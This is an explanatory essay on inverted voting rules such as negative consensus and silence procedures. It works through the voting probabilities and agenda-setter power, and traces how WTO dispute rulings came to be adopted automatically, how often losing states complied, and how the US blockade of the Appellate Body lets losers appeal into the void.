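# Reverse qualified majority and negative consensus: decisions that take effect unless states block them

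## How a vote works when silence counts as consent

International organisations usually adopt a decision when enough member states support it. Under an inverted rule, a proposal takes effect unless enough members vote against it in time. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which runs the main global trade agreements, adopts rulings in trade disputes this way. *The Reverse Majority Voting under the 'Six Pack'* (2014) examines the inverted vote that the European Union (EU) wrote into its laws on government deficits in 2011. Political scientists often call this kind of rule reverse majority voting. *Reverse Majority Voting in Comparative Perspective* (Van Aken and Artige, 2013) applies the name to WTO disputes, European budget rules and EU duties on dumped imports. If states one day develop AI together, they could in principle use such a rule to act on a safety warning without first getting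 everyone's agreement.

### One proposal, ten states, five rules

Suppose a common body proposes that ten states suspend a shared programme. Four states are in favour, three are against, and three don't respond.

Under positive consensus, a proposal passes only if no member present objects. Three states object here, so it fails, though one objection would have been enough. The WTO makes its ordinary decisions this way. In February 2025, a handful of its 166 members blocked a request from 66 others to add an agreement on electronic commerce to WTO law, as Van den Bossche recounts in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision Making*.

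If adoption requires seven votes, the proposal fails again because it has only four. The EU's equivalent threshold is the qualified majority, which the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* page defines as 55% of member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

If rejecting a proposal takes seven votes and only three states vote against it, the proposal stands. A reverse qualified majority applies the same rule with the EU's voting weights, so a proposal passes unless a qualified majority rejects it.

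Under negative consensus, a proposal passes unless every member agrees to reject it, so a single supporter is enough to pass it. Under Article 6.1 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), for example, a complaining state gets a panel to hear its case unless the members decide by consensus not to set one up.

Finally, the proposal might take effect at a deadline unless any single state objects. Three do, and it fails.

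One formula covers all the inverted versions. Let n be the number of voters and R the rejection threshold, the number of votes needed to stop a proposal. The proposal survives up to R − 1 rejections, so it needs at least n − (R − 1), or n − R + 1, states that do not vote to reject it. With ten states, that is four if R = 7, one if R = 10 and all ten if R = 1. A state counts toward this number whether it supports the proposal, abstains, misses the meeting or fails to reply.

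Leaving population aside, the formula shows that 27 − 15 + 1 = 13 of the EU's 27 members are needed to stop a reverse qualified majority from rejecting a proposal. Fewer can be enough when population is counted, because four states with more than 35% of the EU's population between them can block rejection, just as they can block adoption in an ordinary vote.

To see how much difference this makes, suppose each state independently favours the proposal with probability 0.6 and otherwise votes against it, with no abstentions. The number of supporters then follows a binomial distribution. The last column repeats the calculation for a proposal that each state favours with probability 0.3.

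| Rule | Proposal takes effect if | Chance at 0.6 | Chance at 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive consensus | nobody objects | 0.6% | under 0.001% |
| Seven to adopt | at least 7 vote for it | 38% | 1% |
| Seven to reject | at least 4 do not reject it | 95% | 35% |
| Negative consensus | at least 1 does not reject it | 99.99% | 97% |
| Any one state can object | nobody objects | 0.6% | under 0.001% |

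Turning the seven-vote question round moves the chance from 38% to 95% without changing any government's mind.

That is desirable only if the proposal is sound. If governments can't tell a mistaken proposal from a sound one, and back each with probability 0.6, both kinds stand 95% of the time under seven-to-reject. Suppose instead that governments can roughly tell them apart, and back sound proposals with probability 0.6 and mistaken ones with probability 0.3. If the proposing body produces equal numbers of each, about 3% of the proposals that pass under seven-to-adopt are mistaken, compared with 27% under seven-to-reject. But seven-to-adopt blocks 62% of the sound proposals, while seven-to-reject blocks only 5%. Which error matters more depends on the subject. The results also depend heavily on the proposer's track record. If nine in ten of its proposals are sound, the mistaken share under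 seven-to-reject drops to about 4%. Under negative consensus the vote filters out almost nothing, so the proposer's own judgement is nearly the only safeguard.

### States do not vote independently

The assumption that states vote independently is wrong, because governments belong to alliances, read each other's intelligence and trade votes. If the ten states instead form two blocs of five, each voting as one and favouring the proposal with probability 0.6, seven-to-adopt requires both blocs in favour, which happens 36% of the time. Seven-to-reject requires both blocs against, so the proposal stands 84% of the time. The gap between these rules is still large but smaller than before, and the chance of adoption under positive consensus rises from 0.6% to 36%. If all ten states follow one leader, every rule in the table gives 60%. So the table probably exaggerates how much the choice of rule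 matters among states that tend to vote together.

A second problem works in the opposite direction, because how a government votes depends on how it expects the vote to go. Novak (2014), in *Decisions made by consensus in the Council of the European Union*, found that ministers who see they will lose generally don't make their opposition public. Novak (2013), in *The Silence of Ministers*, gives a motive: ministers expect voters at home to blame them for failing to defend the national interest, and a recorded defeat makes the failure public.

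In an ordinary vote, this reticence makes the majority look bigger than it is without changing the result. Under an inverted rule it can decide the outcome. If seven states must reject a measure to block it, a government that expects only four others to do so has little reason to join them, and its silence discourages the remaining opponents. If half of the opponents in the ten-state example keep quiet, so that each state votes to reject with probability 0.2 rather than 0.4, the proposal passes 99.9% of the time. A record with no rejections is therefore weak evidence that the members agreed.

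### Abstention, absence and the veto that stays

The effect of an abstention depends on which total the threshold is a fraction of. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) distinguishes four possible totals: the nominal size of the body, its size without vacant seats, the members present, and the members who did not abstain. With any of the first three, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. This is how abstentions count under qualified majority in the Council of the European Union.

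Under an inverted rule, states vote on whether to reject a proposal, so an abstention that counts as a "no" counts against rejection and helps the proposal survive. The threshold for rejection is undefined unless the rule states whether it is a percentage of all members or of votes cast. Suppose there are ten states, a 70% threshold and three abstentions. If the threshold applies to all members, rejection takes seven votes, so every state that did not abstain must vote to reject. If it applies to votes cast, five of the seven are enough.

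Under a silence procedure, the chair circulates a text with a deadline, and the text passes if no state objects by then. NATO uses this procedure and requires objections to be in writing, according to Leo Michel's 2024 memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI). A single state can block the text, so this is formally an inverted rule with R = 1. In practice it is very close to positive consensus, because the formula still requires ten states out of ten.

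Under strict unanimity, every state has to say yes, so an absent or undecided government blocks a proposal by doing nothing. A silence procedure removes that obstacle. If half of the opponents keep quiet, as above, the chance of passing rises from 0.6% under strict unanimity to about 11% under a silence procedure, and the whole increase comes from states that chose not to object.

A silence procedure differs even less from positive consensus as the WTO practises it. *Silence in WTO* (Marceau, Walker and Koumadoraki, 2022) points out that the WTO already equates silence with acquiescence, since consensus requires only that no member present formally objects. Under a 1995 statement on decision-making procedures, members also assume that an absent state has no objection. A silence procedure may make the veto slightly easier to use, because a government can object by letter without sending anyone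 to the meeting. The deadline also doesn't force a decision on a reluctant member. At NATO, for example, the text normally goes back to committee when an ally breaks silence by objecting.

The current debate over WTO reform supports this. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026) sorts the members' proposals by the legal change each would require, and puts silence procedures among the tools that change practice but keep the formal veto. WTO members could write a silence procedure into their rules of procedure, whereas an amendment to the consensus rule itself would take effect only once every member accepted it. Members lose the veto only when R rises to two or more, so governments that want to keep theirs have much less to fear from a silence procedure than from that change.

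Still, staying silent and voting yes are politically different acts. In 1999 the Greek government let NATO's air campaign over Kosovo go ahead by not breaking silence, although polls showed 95% of the Greek public opposed intervention. It then stayed out of the combat missions. Michel thinks the difference between silence and a yes vote mattered enormously in that case. *The Rule of Non-Opposition*, a study of decisions by consensus, distinguishes more generally between a logic of approval and a logic of consent. An inverted rule requires only consent, which helps explain how a government can accept a measure it could never defend voting for.

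### The proposer's advantage

When a minority can keep a proposal from being blocked, whoever drafts the proposal gains power. The usual way to analyse this is the agenda-setter model from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978), developed with local spending referendums in mind. An official who wants the largest possible budget makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they refuse, they get a fallback fixed in advance by law, such as no spending or last year's budget. (In Oregon the fallback for a school district grew by 6% a year from a base tied to its spending in 1916.) Voters choose between the offer and the fallback, and cannot vote for their own ideal budget. The official therefore asks for the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback, and the worse the fallback is for voters, the larger that budget can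 be.

The same reasoning applies to the ten states. Suppose the proposal sets each state's yearly contribution to a common fund. The states' ideal amounts are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 million euros, and the fallback is zero. A state dislikes an amount above its ideal as much as one equally far below it, so a state that wants 4 million will accept anything up to 8 million rather than nothing. The proposer wants the contribution to be as large as possible.

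Under seven-to-adopt, the proposer has to satisfy the seven most willing states. The seventh wants 4 million, so the ceiling is 8 million. Under seven-to-reject, the proposer only has to keep four states from voting no. The fourth most willing state wants 7 million, so the ceiling rises to 14 million, even though that is more than any state's ideal and six of the ten would vote against it. The ceiling is 20 million under negative consensus and 2 million when any one state can block the proposal by objecting. A better fallback lowers the ceiling under both seven-vote rules. If refusal leaves contributions at 3 million rather than zero, the ceiling falls to 5 million under seven-to-adopt and 11 million under seven-to-reject.

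If R of the n states must vote against a proposal to block it, the proposer can obtain anything that n − R + 1 states find at least as good as the fallback, because the other R − 1 states are too few to block it.

These figures are upper limits, and a real proposer may stay well below them. Romer and Rosenthal assume a proposer who always wants more and knows every voter's preferences, but a panel of judges or engineers may not want the most it can get. They also assume full turnout, voters who decide independently, and a single vote. Lower turnout helps the proposer under an inverted rule, since every missing vote counts in its favor.

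The setter may gain much more if it can hold more than one vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a setter that makes proposals over several rounds, with the winner of each vote becoming the fallback for the next. In each round, the setter proposes its favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the current fallback. Voters who foresee the whole sequence still agree, because refusing would lead to a final result that a majority likes less. Given enough rounds, the setter gets its favourite policy from any starting point, provided that for every other policy there is an alternative that the setter and a majority both prefer. This condition almost always holds when policies vary in three or more dimensions, and it always holds when the setter can attach side payments. With side payments, the result extends to any voting rule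 that gives nobody a veto.

No single state has a veto when rejection takes seven states, but every state has one if a single objection is enough. Applying the theorem to inverted votes is an extrapolation, though it's hard to see why a setter who needs only four states would do worse than one who needs a majority. The result depends on there being a last round. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which endless reconsideration severely constrains the setter. The practical question for anyone designing an inverted rule is therefore whether, and how often, the proposer may submit a revised text after a rejection.

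### Five features of an inverted rule

Two inverted rules with the same threshold can work quite differently. Most of the difference comes down to five features.

- The proposer is the body whose proposal takes effect by default, such as the European Commission (the EU's executive) or a WTO panel. The higher the rejection threshold, the more depends on its competence and its motives.
- The rejection threshold is the number or weight of votes needed to stop the proposal. It includes the base for the count, and also whether the state that the measure targets has a vote.
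- The objection window is the time members have to reject. A government has to notice the proposal, consult its capital and, if R is seven, find six partners. Marceau and colleagues stress that WTO members must know what is up for decision before their silence can mean anything, which is why the agenda of a meeting matters. A very short window mostly measures who was paying attention.
- The effect during the window can go either way. Some measures wait until the window closes. Others apply at once, and a later rejection can then undo only what is still reversible.
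- The rule for ending the measure decides who can keep it going. If four states out of ten saved a measure from rejection, and repeal takes seven votes in favour, the same four can keep it in force for as long as they like. If repeal takes positive consensus, one state can. An expiry date puts the burden back on those who want the measure to continue.

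## How WTO rulings came to be adopted automatically

The WTO inherited its dispute system from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that set the rules for most world trade from 1948 to 1995. A GATT member that thought another was breaking those rules could ask for a panel, in later years usually three independent experts, to judge the complaint. The panel's report had no legal force until the members adopted it by positive consensus, which any member could block, including the government that had lost the case.

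### How often losers used their veto

GATT members let most rulings through, adopting 96 of the 136 reports counted in *GATT disputes*, a 2018 WTO compilation. The compilation attributes 28 of the 40 failures to a block by the respondent, the state that faced the complaint. Of the other 12 reports, nine never came up for adoption, members only took note of two, and the parties never agreed on the status of one.

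The rate varied a lot over time:

| Period | Reports | Not adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1955–59 | 11 | 82% |
| 1960–64 | 7 | 0% |
| 1970–74 | 7 | 0% |
| 1990–95 | 27 | 59% |
| All other years | 84 | 18% |
| 1948–95 | 136 | 29% |

The figure for the late 1950s probably isn't cause for alarm. In *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases*, Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa (1993) traced the outcomes of 207 complaints filed between 1948 and 1989. Of the 15 complaints from before 1960 that ended in a ruling of violation, the losing party fully satisfied 12 and partly satisfied three. When members never acted on a panel report, it was usually because the two sides had already settled.

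Real resistance had increased by the 1980s. Zimmermann (2006), in *Negotiating the review of the WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding*, describes governments using their veto to block panels, reports and retaliation in sensitive cases. Complainants also withdrew or abandoned 35% of complaints in the 1980s, compared with under 20% in the 1950s and 1970s. Some of those withdrawals were harmless, but Hudec and colleagues suspect that respondents were fighting harder and discouraging complainants. If so, the number of blocked reports understates the veto's effect. *The Evolution and Utilization of the GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism* offers a complementary explanation for the surge in blocking, based on a model in which a loser's incentive to block depends on how legally controversial the ruling is.

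Two losing governments made opposite choices in June 1989, according to the trade news service SUNS (1989). Norway reluctantly let a ruling against it pass, although opponents had collected more than 200,000 signatures, and said it didn't yet know how it would comply. Canada had brought a case against Japan over timber tariffs and lost, and it again held up the report, since a losing complainant could use the veto too.

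Delay could also change the result. A single panel heard four linked disputes, one about a US tax break for exporters and three about the income tax practices of France, Belgium and the Netherlands. It ruled against the three European governments in reports published in 1977. Members adopted those reports only in December 1981, and attached an understanding that, as Hudec and colleagues read it, amounted to a ruling that the three governments had committed no violation.

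The need for consent could weaken a case even before there was a report. In May 1985 the United States imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua, which complained to GATT. Members set up a panel with limited terms of reference. The panel accepted that GATT protected each state's essential security interests, added that states should weigh those interests against the need for stable trade, and made no recommendation about the embargo. Nicaragua protested that the panel should have recommended withdrawal or compensation. Members never adopted the report, and the embargo lasted until March 1990. The report contained little for the United States to block, but the United States could have vetoed the creation of the panel. It could therefore bargain over the terms of reference, which probably explains why they were limited.

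### The bargain of December 1991

GATT members first tried a smaller reform. From 1 May 1989 they applied, on a trial basis, new time limits for consultations and panel work and new rules for setting up panels and choosing their members. These changes made it easier to obtain a ruling, but Zimmermann notes that adopting one still required consensus, so any member could block it.

The share of reports adopted then fell to 41% in 1990–95. The reform was not necessarily the cause, since more of the disputes in those years arose under separate agreements on subsidies and anti-dumping duties, where adoption had always been less common (10 of 21 reports). The United States, the European Community (the EU's predecessor), Japan and Canada had also left five adopted reports unimplemented between them, and tied compliance to the outcome of the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations then under way.

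In those negotiations the United States wanted automatic adoption, while the Community wanted to keep consensus. The Community, like many other governments, also wanted the United States to stop pursuing trade grievances unilaterally. Frustrated with GATT, the United States had been doing so under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which Congress had strengthened in 1988.

On 19 December 1991 the negotiators agreed that members would need a consensus to refuse a panel or reject a report, and that in return governments would give up unilateral action. To keep the United States' support, they dropped a requirement that members bring their domestic trade laws into line, so Section 301 could remain law. Governments signed the package in 1994, and it took effect on 1 January 1995. Article 23 of the WTO Understanding preserves the exchange by barring a member from deciding for itself that another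 has broken the rules and from retaliating without authorisation.

The GATT record makes the two opening positions easy to understand. The United States had filed 93 of the 316 complaints, more than any other member. The Community was the respondent in 19 of the 40 reports that members left unadopted, compared with 13 for the United States. The United States' confidence that it would come out ahead is harder to understand. It had also faced 91 complaints, and complainants won 77% of rulings between 1948 and 1989, so automatic adoption was bound to hurt it often.

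Elsig and Eckhardt (2014) call the creation of the new system one of the most puzzling outcomes in international politics in the 1990s. In their explanation, negotiators couldn't know who would gain and relied on what they had learned from GATT practice. The new right of appeal presumably also helped, since it gave the losing side some protection against a badly reasoned report.

Domestic politics may also help explain why governments accepted automatic adoption. Hudec and colleagues suggest that a government can find it easier to lose a case than to settle, because it can then blame GATT law for an unpopular change. A veto weakens that excuse, because voters can punish a government for letting through a ruling it could have blocked, as Norway's petitioners presumably intended. Under automatic adoption, ministers can truthfully say that they could not have blocked the ruling.

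### Four decisions that take effect by default

Every WTO member has a seat on the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), which takes its decisions by consensus under Article 2.4 of the WTO Understanding. For the four decisions below, a proposal passes unless there is a consensus against it.

| Decision | Article | When it takes effect | What can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set up a panel | 6.1 | At the latest, the second meeting with the request on the agenda | Consensus against a panel |
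| Adopt a panel report | 16.4 | 20 to 60 days after circulation | Consensus against adoption; an appeal suspends it |
| Adopt an appeal report | 17.14 | Within 30 days of circulation | Consensus against adoption |
| Authorise retaliation | 22.6 | Within 30 days of the end of the compliance period | Consensus against it; arbitration can delay it |

Suppose that state A complains on 1 January about a duty that state B charges on its steel. The two must first try to settle. If they haven't done so after 60 days, A can ask for a panel. (In urgent cases, such as those about perishable goods, it can ask after 20.)

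B can delay the decision by objecting at the first meeting. The EU did this in July 2026 to a Russian request about the EU's carbon border levy, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026). At the second meeting, an objection from B has no effect. The DSB set up a panel on Indian incentives for batteries and electric vehicles in February 2026, on China's second request, according to LexisNexis' *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal* (2026). B also can't stall by refusing to agree on the panellists, because after 20 days A can have the WTO's Director-General appoint them.

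The panel should finish within six months, and the Understanding sets a limit of nine months from the panel's establishment to the circulation of its report. Members then have at least 20 days to read the report. Any member with objections must submit them in writing at least 10 days before the DSB meets to consider it. The objections are recorded, but the DSB adopts the report unless all members agree not to.

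B's remaining option is to appeal, which suspends adoption until the appeal ends. Three of the Appellate Body's seven members hear the case, on points of law only, and have at most 90 days. Their report binds both sides unless the DSB decides by consensus not to adopt it. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so an appeal now leaves the panel report unadopted indefinitely.

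If B loses, it gets a reasonable period to comply. If A and B can't agree on its length, an arbitrator sets it, with 15 months as the guideline maximum. If B still hasn't complied by the end of that period, A may ask to suspend trade concessions, which normally means charging punitive tariffs on B's exports up to the value of the harm. B can contest the amount, and arbitrators then have until 60 days after the end of the compliance period to set it. The DSB must authorise the amount they approve, again unless it rejects the request by consensus.

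In all four decisions, rejection requires the agreement of the entire membership. *Judicial Lawmaking at the WTO* (2017) points out that even the winning state must therefore consent to rejecting a ruling, whereas under GATT the losing state had to consent to adopting it.

The winning state has to attend the meeting, because absence counts as having no objection and a motion to reject the report would pass if nobody present opposed it. A missing state therefore helps the rejection, unlike in the ten-state example. This hardly matters in practice, because a government that has spent a year or more on a case can send someone to Geneva.

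A deal with the winner might not be enough to block the report either. Suppose A and B reach a deal and both now want the report rejected. State C, which exports steel to B and faces the same duty, can prevent the rejection by objecting alone.

Because the vote is so unlikely to block a ruling, the Understanding's safeguards apply before it. Citizens of the disputing states may not sit on the panel unless both sides agree. Both sides see an interim report and can ask the panel to review parts of it. Article 19.2 forbids panels and the Appellate Body from adding to members' obligations. The right of appeal was the main safeguard because it alone let someone other than the panel correct a legal mistake.

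Automatic adoption also has an exception. GATT allowed a state to complain about "any other situation" that deprived it of expected benefits, even if nobody had broken a rule or taken a measure against it. Under Article 26.2, adoption of rulings on these complaints still follows the 1989 procedures, which require positive consensus. Governments therefore kept their veto over the vaguest kind of claim, where a panel would have the most freedom to invent obligations.

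### The adoption record

WTO members had brought 617 disputes by July 2023, according to one count. The original proceedings in these disputes produced 202 panel reports and 124 appeal reports, not counting later panels on whether the losing member had complied. Members have since filed about 30 more complaints, bringing the total to 646 by September 2026. They filed 13 in 2025, up from 10 in 2024, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). Six of the 2025 complaints concerned the Trump administration's tariffs, according to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026).

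The count of reports is harder to update. The WTO's online *Panel Reports* library listed 267 in early 2026, but it seems to include compliance panels, so the difference from 202 mostly reflects a wider definition. The total also includes some reports that the losing side appealed after 2019 and that members never adopted.

As far as is known, members have never rejected a report by negative consensus. This is very little evidence that the reports were good. The winning party will almost never agree to reject a ruling in its favor, so the record would be the same if half of the reports were badly reasoned.

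Under automatic adoption, a losing state that would once have blocked a report now appeals it. *The Evolution and Utilization of the GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism* uses the same model to explain both GATT-era blocking and the very frequent appeals at the WTO. Counting only original proceedings, there were about six appeal reports for every ten panel reports. According to the WTO's *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case, EU appeals ruling* (2025), on 24 November 2025 the DSB adopted a report on Colombian duties on frozen fries, and the EU announced that it was appealing a report on its own duties on Indonesian steel.

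### Automatic does not mean fast

The official timetable is long even if nobody misses a deadline. If the DSB meets monthly, A's complaint of 1 January leads to a panel in April. Under Article 20, the DSB should consider the report within nine months of setting up the panel, or within 12 if there is an appeal. A therefore gets its ruling about a year after complaining, or about 15 months after if there is an appeal. If there is an appeal and B then does nothing during the full 15 months allowed for compliance, A gets permission to retaliate roughly 31 months after complaining.

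Actual cases take longer. In January 1999 the European Community complained about a US copyright law that let many bars, shops and restaurants play broadcast music without paying royalties. Nobody appealed, yet the DSB adopted the report only in July 2000, 18 months after the complaint. The report on frozen fries came from a compliance panel, which examined whether Colombia had done what the original ruling required. The DSB adopted it six years after the EU opened the dispute in November 2019. These two cases may not be typical, but neither dispute was obscure or badly run.

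The disputed measure stays in force while the panel works, because the Understanding has no procedure for suspending it. Hudec and colleagues noticed the same weakness under GATT, where a government could restrict farm imports after a heavy harvest and lift the restriction before any panel had reported. Negative consensus removes only the delay that a hostile member could cause by blocking a decision. Most of the time goes on fact-finding, legal argument and the compliance period, which no voting rule can shorten.

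### How often losers complied

When governments debated an automatic right to a panel in the 1970s, some warned that if rulings of violation became routine, losing governments would ignore many of them. This fear was reasonable, because a veto lets losing governments block the rulings they are least willing to obey. Removing it should therefore make the average adopted ruling harder to enforce.

A lower compliance rate under the WTO would not prove that automatic adoption had failed. Suppose losing states can block rulings, and they allow seven out of ten to be adopted and obey six of those. The compliance rate for adopted rulings is then 86%. If all ten were adopted automatically and the losing states obeyed eight, the rate would fall to 80%, even though they had obeyed two more rulings.

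GATT's record sets a high standard for comparison. Of the 67 rulings of violation with known results between 1948 and 1989, the complainant got full satisfaction in 67%, partial satisfaction in 22% and nothing worthwhile in 10%. In eight of the 45 full successes, the measure ended for reasons unrelated to the ruling. All seven failures followed panel reports published in 1983 or later. One of the seven concerned Canadian duties on European beef, and the database of WTO's *Reports* marks that panel report as never adopted.

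The evidence for the WTO is less direct. By the end of June 2003, members had adopted reports in 89 disputes, and 77 of these found at least one violation. Only 13 disputes had gone to a compliance panel, and arbitrators had issued seven awards on the size of retaliation. This suggests that most losers did enough to satisfy the winner, though some still had time to comply and some winners may have decided that another round wasn't worthwhile.

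More recent evidence comes from the DSB's agenda, where Article 21.6 keeps an adopted ruling until the issue is resolved and requires the loser to report on its progress before each meeting. In mid-2026 the United States was reporting on four matters, the EU on two and Indonesia on one, according to World Trade Scanner's *Leading Solar and Electronics Producer China Asks for WTO Panel against India* (2026). Kanth's *WTO: Two panels established* (2025) reports China's complaint in June 2025 that the United States had for years failed to implement several rulings. China is not a neutral observer, but the agenda supports its complaint. Still, seven unresolved matters is a small number for a system that has produced more than 200 panel reports.

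Palmeter and Mavroidis (2012), in *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*, credit negative consensus with making WTO dispute settlement probably the most effective system of adjudication between states in international law. On the evidence above, that seems fair for the average case but much too generous for rulings that a powerful loser doesn't want to comply with. The best example is the copyright ruling, which the DSB adopted in 2000. According to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026), the United States was still filing status reports on it in June 2026, the latest being addendum 246.

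Retaliation is the only sanction left at that point. The DSB authorises it by default, but the winner has to carry it out alone. A small country's tariff barely affects a large economy, and it raises prices for the small country's own consumers. To address this, Uruguay and Brazil proposed in the 1960s that GATT members retaliate together on behalf of a developing country that had won its case. The other members agreed only to new mediation procedures and minor changes, and the 1994 Understanding still leaves retaliation to the winner.

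## How one member stopped WTO appeals

Negative consensus protects a WTO ruling only once it comes up for adoption. Appointing the judges who hear appeals requires positive consensus. Under Article 17.2 of the WTO Understanding, the DSB appoints the seven members of the Appellate Body to four-year terms and can reappoint each of them once. The text doesn't exempt these appointments from the ordinary consensus rule in Article 2.4, so any member government can keep a seat empty by objecting. Filling seven seats on four-year terms takes nearly two such decisions a year, which gives governments frequent chances to block one.

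### How the seats emptied

The United States had opposed individual judges before 2017. *Arrested norm development* (Lamp, 2025) describes a gradual escalation in which the United States first declined to renominate its own nationals and then blocked the reappointment of other countries' judges. In 2016, under President Obama, it refused a South Korean judge a second term. From 2017, it refused to let the DSB start selecting any judges.

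The Appellate Body had seven judges in early 2017, four by the end of that year and three by October 2018, the minimum for hearing an appeal. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the three ended, and the body could no longer take a case. The last judge left in November 2020.

The United States continued the blockade under President Biden and into President Trump's second term. A group of members first formally proposed filling the seats in November 2017 and has repeated the proposal at almost every regular DSB meeting since. The United States blocked it for the 100th time in September 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. On 24 November, Colombia introduced it for the 102nd time on behalf of 132 of the WTO's 166 members, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026),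 and the United States blocked it again.

### Appeals that never end

Suppose a panel rules against state B's duty on steel from state A, and B files an appeal. Under Article 16.4, the DSB can't consider the panel report for adoption until the appeal is complete. Nobody is there to hear the appeal, so it is never completed, which trade lawyers call "appealing into the void". The DSB never holds the vote, which B had no hope of winning, and A gets no binding ruling, no deadline for compliance and no right to retaliate.

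Rejecting a panel report still formally requires the whole membership to agree, but the losing party has in practice regained the veto it had under GATT. The veto is now slightly easier to use, because the party only has to file a notice of appeal. Article 17.5 sets a 90-day limit on appeals but no consequence for missing it. If the negotiators had added that the panel report stands once the time runs out, members would have lost their right of appeal in the blockade, but the rest of the system would have kept working.

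The online encyclopedia article *Appellate Body* puts the number of rulings appealed into the void at 32 by April 2025. The EU announced an appeal over Indonesian steel in November 2025, and the United States filed another in February 2026. These bring the total to at least 34, unless the parties have since settled or withdrawn some of the earlier appeals.

The American appeal concerned tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act, the US climate and energy law of 2022. On 30 January 2026 a panel found that the extra credits for using domestic content broke three WTO agreements (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). The United States took its appeal to the DSB meeting of 24 February, where it also blocked, for the 95th time, the proposal to fill the Appellate Body's seats (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). But governments that want the Appellate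 Body back also block rulings by appealing to it while it cannot hear cases. Indonesia appealed a ruling on its nickel exports in 2022, which left the EU without a remedy, and the EU left Indonesia without one in 2025 by appealing a ruling on steel.

The count probably understates the effect, just as the number of blocked reports did under GATT, because a losing party can also use the threat of an appeal to bargain. A panel ruled for Chinese Taipei against Indian tariffs on technology products in April 2023. By spring 2026 the DSB had agreed nine times, at both sides' request, to delay considering the report, according to Third World Network. The United States supported such a delay in April 2026 on the understanding that negative consensus would still apply later "unless either party were to appeal the panel report first", according to USTR's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting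 of the WTO* (2026). Chinese Taipei could insist on adoption, but India would then presumably appeal. China and Türkiye have been postponing a report on electric vehicles in the same way since it came out in July 2026.

The bargain of December 1991 was automatic adoption in return for an end to unilateral action, and neither part still holds. In November 2026 Brazil requested a panel on additional US duties of 25% and 12.5%, which followed two Section 301 investigations. The United States objected. A second request will still produce a panel, because negative consensus still applies at that step, but the United States can appeal whatever the panel decides.

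### The American complaints

The United States argues that the Appellate Body made law that no government had agreed to. USTR, which conducts American trade policy, calls the ban on adding to members' obligations vital to sovereignty, because a rule the Appellate Body invented would bind the United States without the approval of Congress. At the October 2026 meeting of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body, the United States identified 56 examples of what it considers such lawmaking from 2000 to 2019.

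METI, Japan's trade ministry, lists five American complaints about the Appellate Body: it missed its 90-day deadline, let judges finish cases after their terms had ended, gave opinions on issues it didn't need to decide, reviewed the meaning of members' domestic laws, and claimed its reports should count as precedent. The complaint about deadlines is hard to answer, since Article 17.5 allows no exceptions. The complaint about precedent is less clear-cut, because governments want similar cases to be decided alike, and an appeal court that ignored its own past reports would give them little guidance.

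The most damaging dispute was over zeroing, a way of calculating anti-dumping duties. Suppose a firm charges 100 euros for a product at home and exports one unit at 90 and another at 110. On average it isn't dumping. An authority that uses zeroing counts the dumping on the second unit as zero instead of minus 10 euros, so it finds 10 euros of dumping on 200 euros of exports, a margin of 5%. In March 2001 the Appellate Body ruled against the European Community's use of zeroing in a case India brought over bed linen. Later rulings extended the ban to every context.

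The American position on zeroing was respectable. Lamp recounts that the European Community and Canada had also believed that the Anti-Dumping Agreement allowed it. But India, Brazil and Japan welcomed the ruling against zeroing. The Understanding also instructs panels and the Appellate Body to clarify WTO law. Clarifying an ambiguous text requires choosing between readings of it, and the government whose reading is rejected will tend to feel that it has acquired a new obligation.

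Other members have offered to meet many of the complaints. In late 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision that covered all five of the concerns on METI's list. The United States rejected it, arguing that the existing text was already clear and that repeating it would change nothing until members understood why the Appellate Body had departed from it. This is a fair point about drafting, but no text could meet that condition. In 2020 Robert Lighthizer, then the US Trade Representative, called for a single stage of arbitration with no appeal, so by then better behaviour from the judges would probably not have been enough to satisfy the United States.

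Colombia and its co-sponsors reply that Article 17.2 requires members to fill vacancies as they arise, whatever they think of past rulings and however long the reform talks take.

### Why members never overruled the judges

GATT governments had foreseen the problem. In 1988, according to Lamp, the European Community observed that letting the losing party veto a ruling made it a judge in its own case, but that without a veto a government might be bound by obligations it had never accepted. The 1994 agreements tried to separate the two issues. Members gave up control over individual rulings but kept the exclusive authority to adopt binding interpretations of the rules, under Article IX:2 of the WTO Agreement, the organisation's founding treaty.

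WTO members have never adopted an authoritative interpretation. A GATT member could block a report it disagreed with, but a WTO member has to start a separate procedure, propose its own interpretation, and win the support of three quarters of the members, or in practice all of them. Changing the text is no easier, because amendments to the Dispute Settlement Understanding need consensus under Article X:8 of the WTO Agreement.

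Andrew Stoler, a US negotiator at the time, recalls that the United States wanted the interpretation procedure to be unusable, so that developing countries couldn't vote to undo parts of the deal. The drafts support his account. The December 1991 draft gave members the power to interpret the agreements, with majority voting as the default. Negotiators added the requirements that made this power hard to use later.

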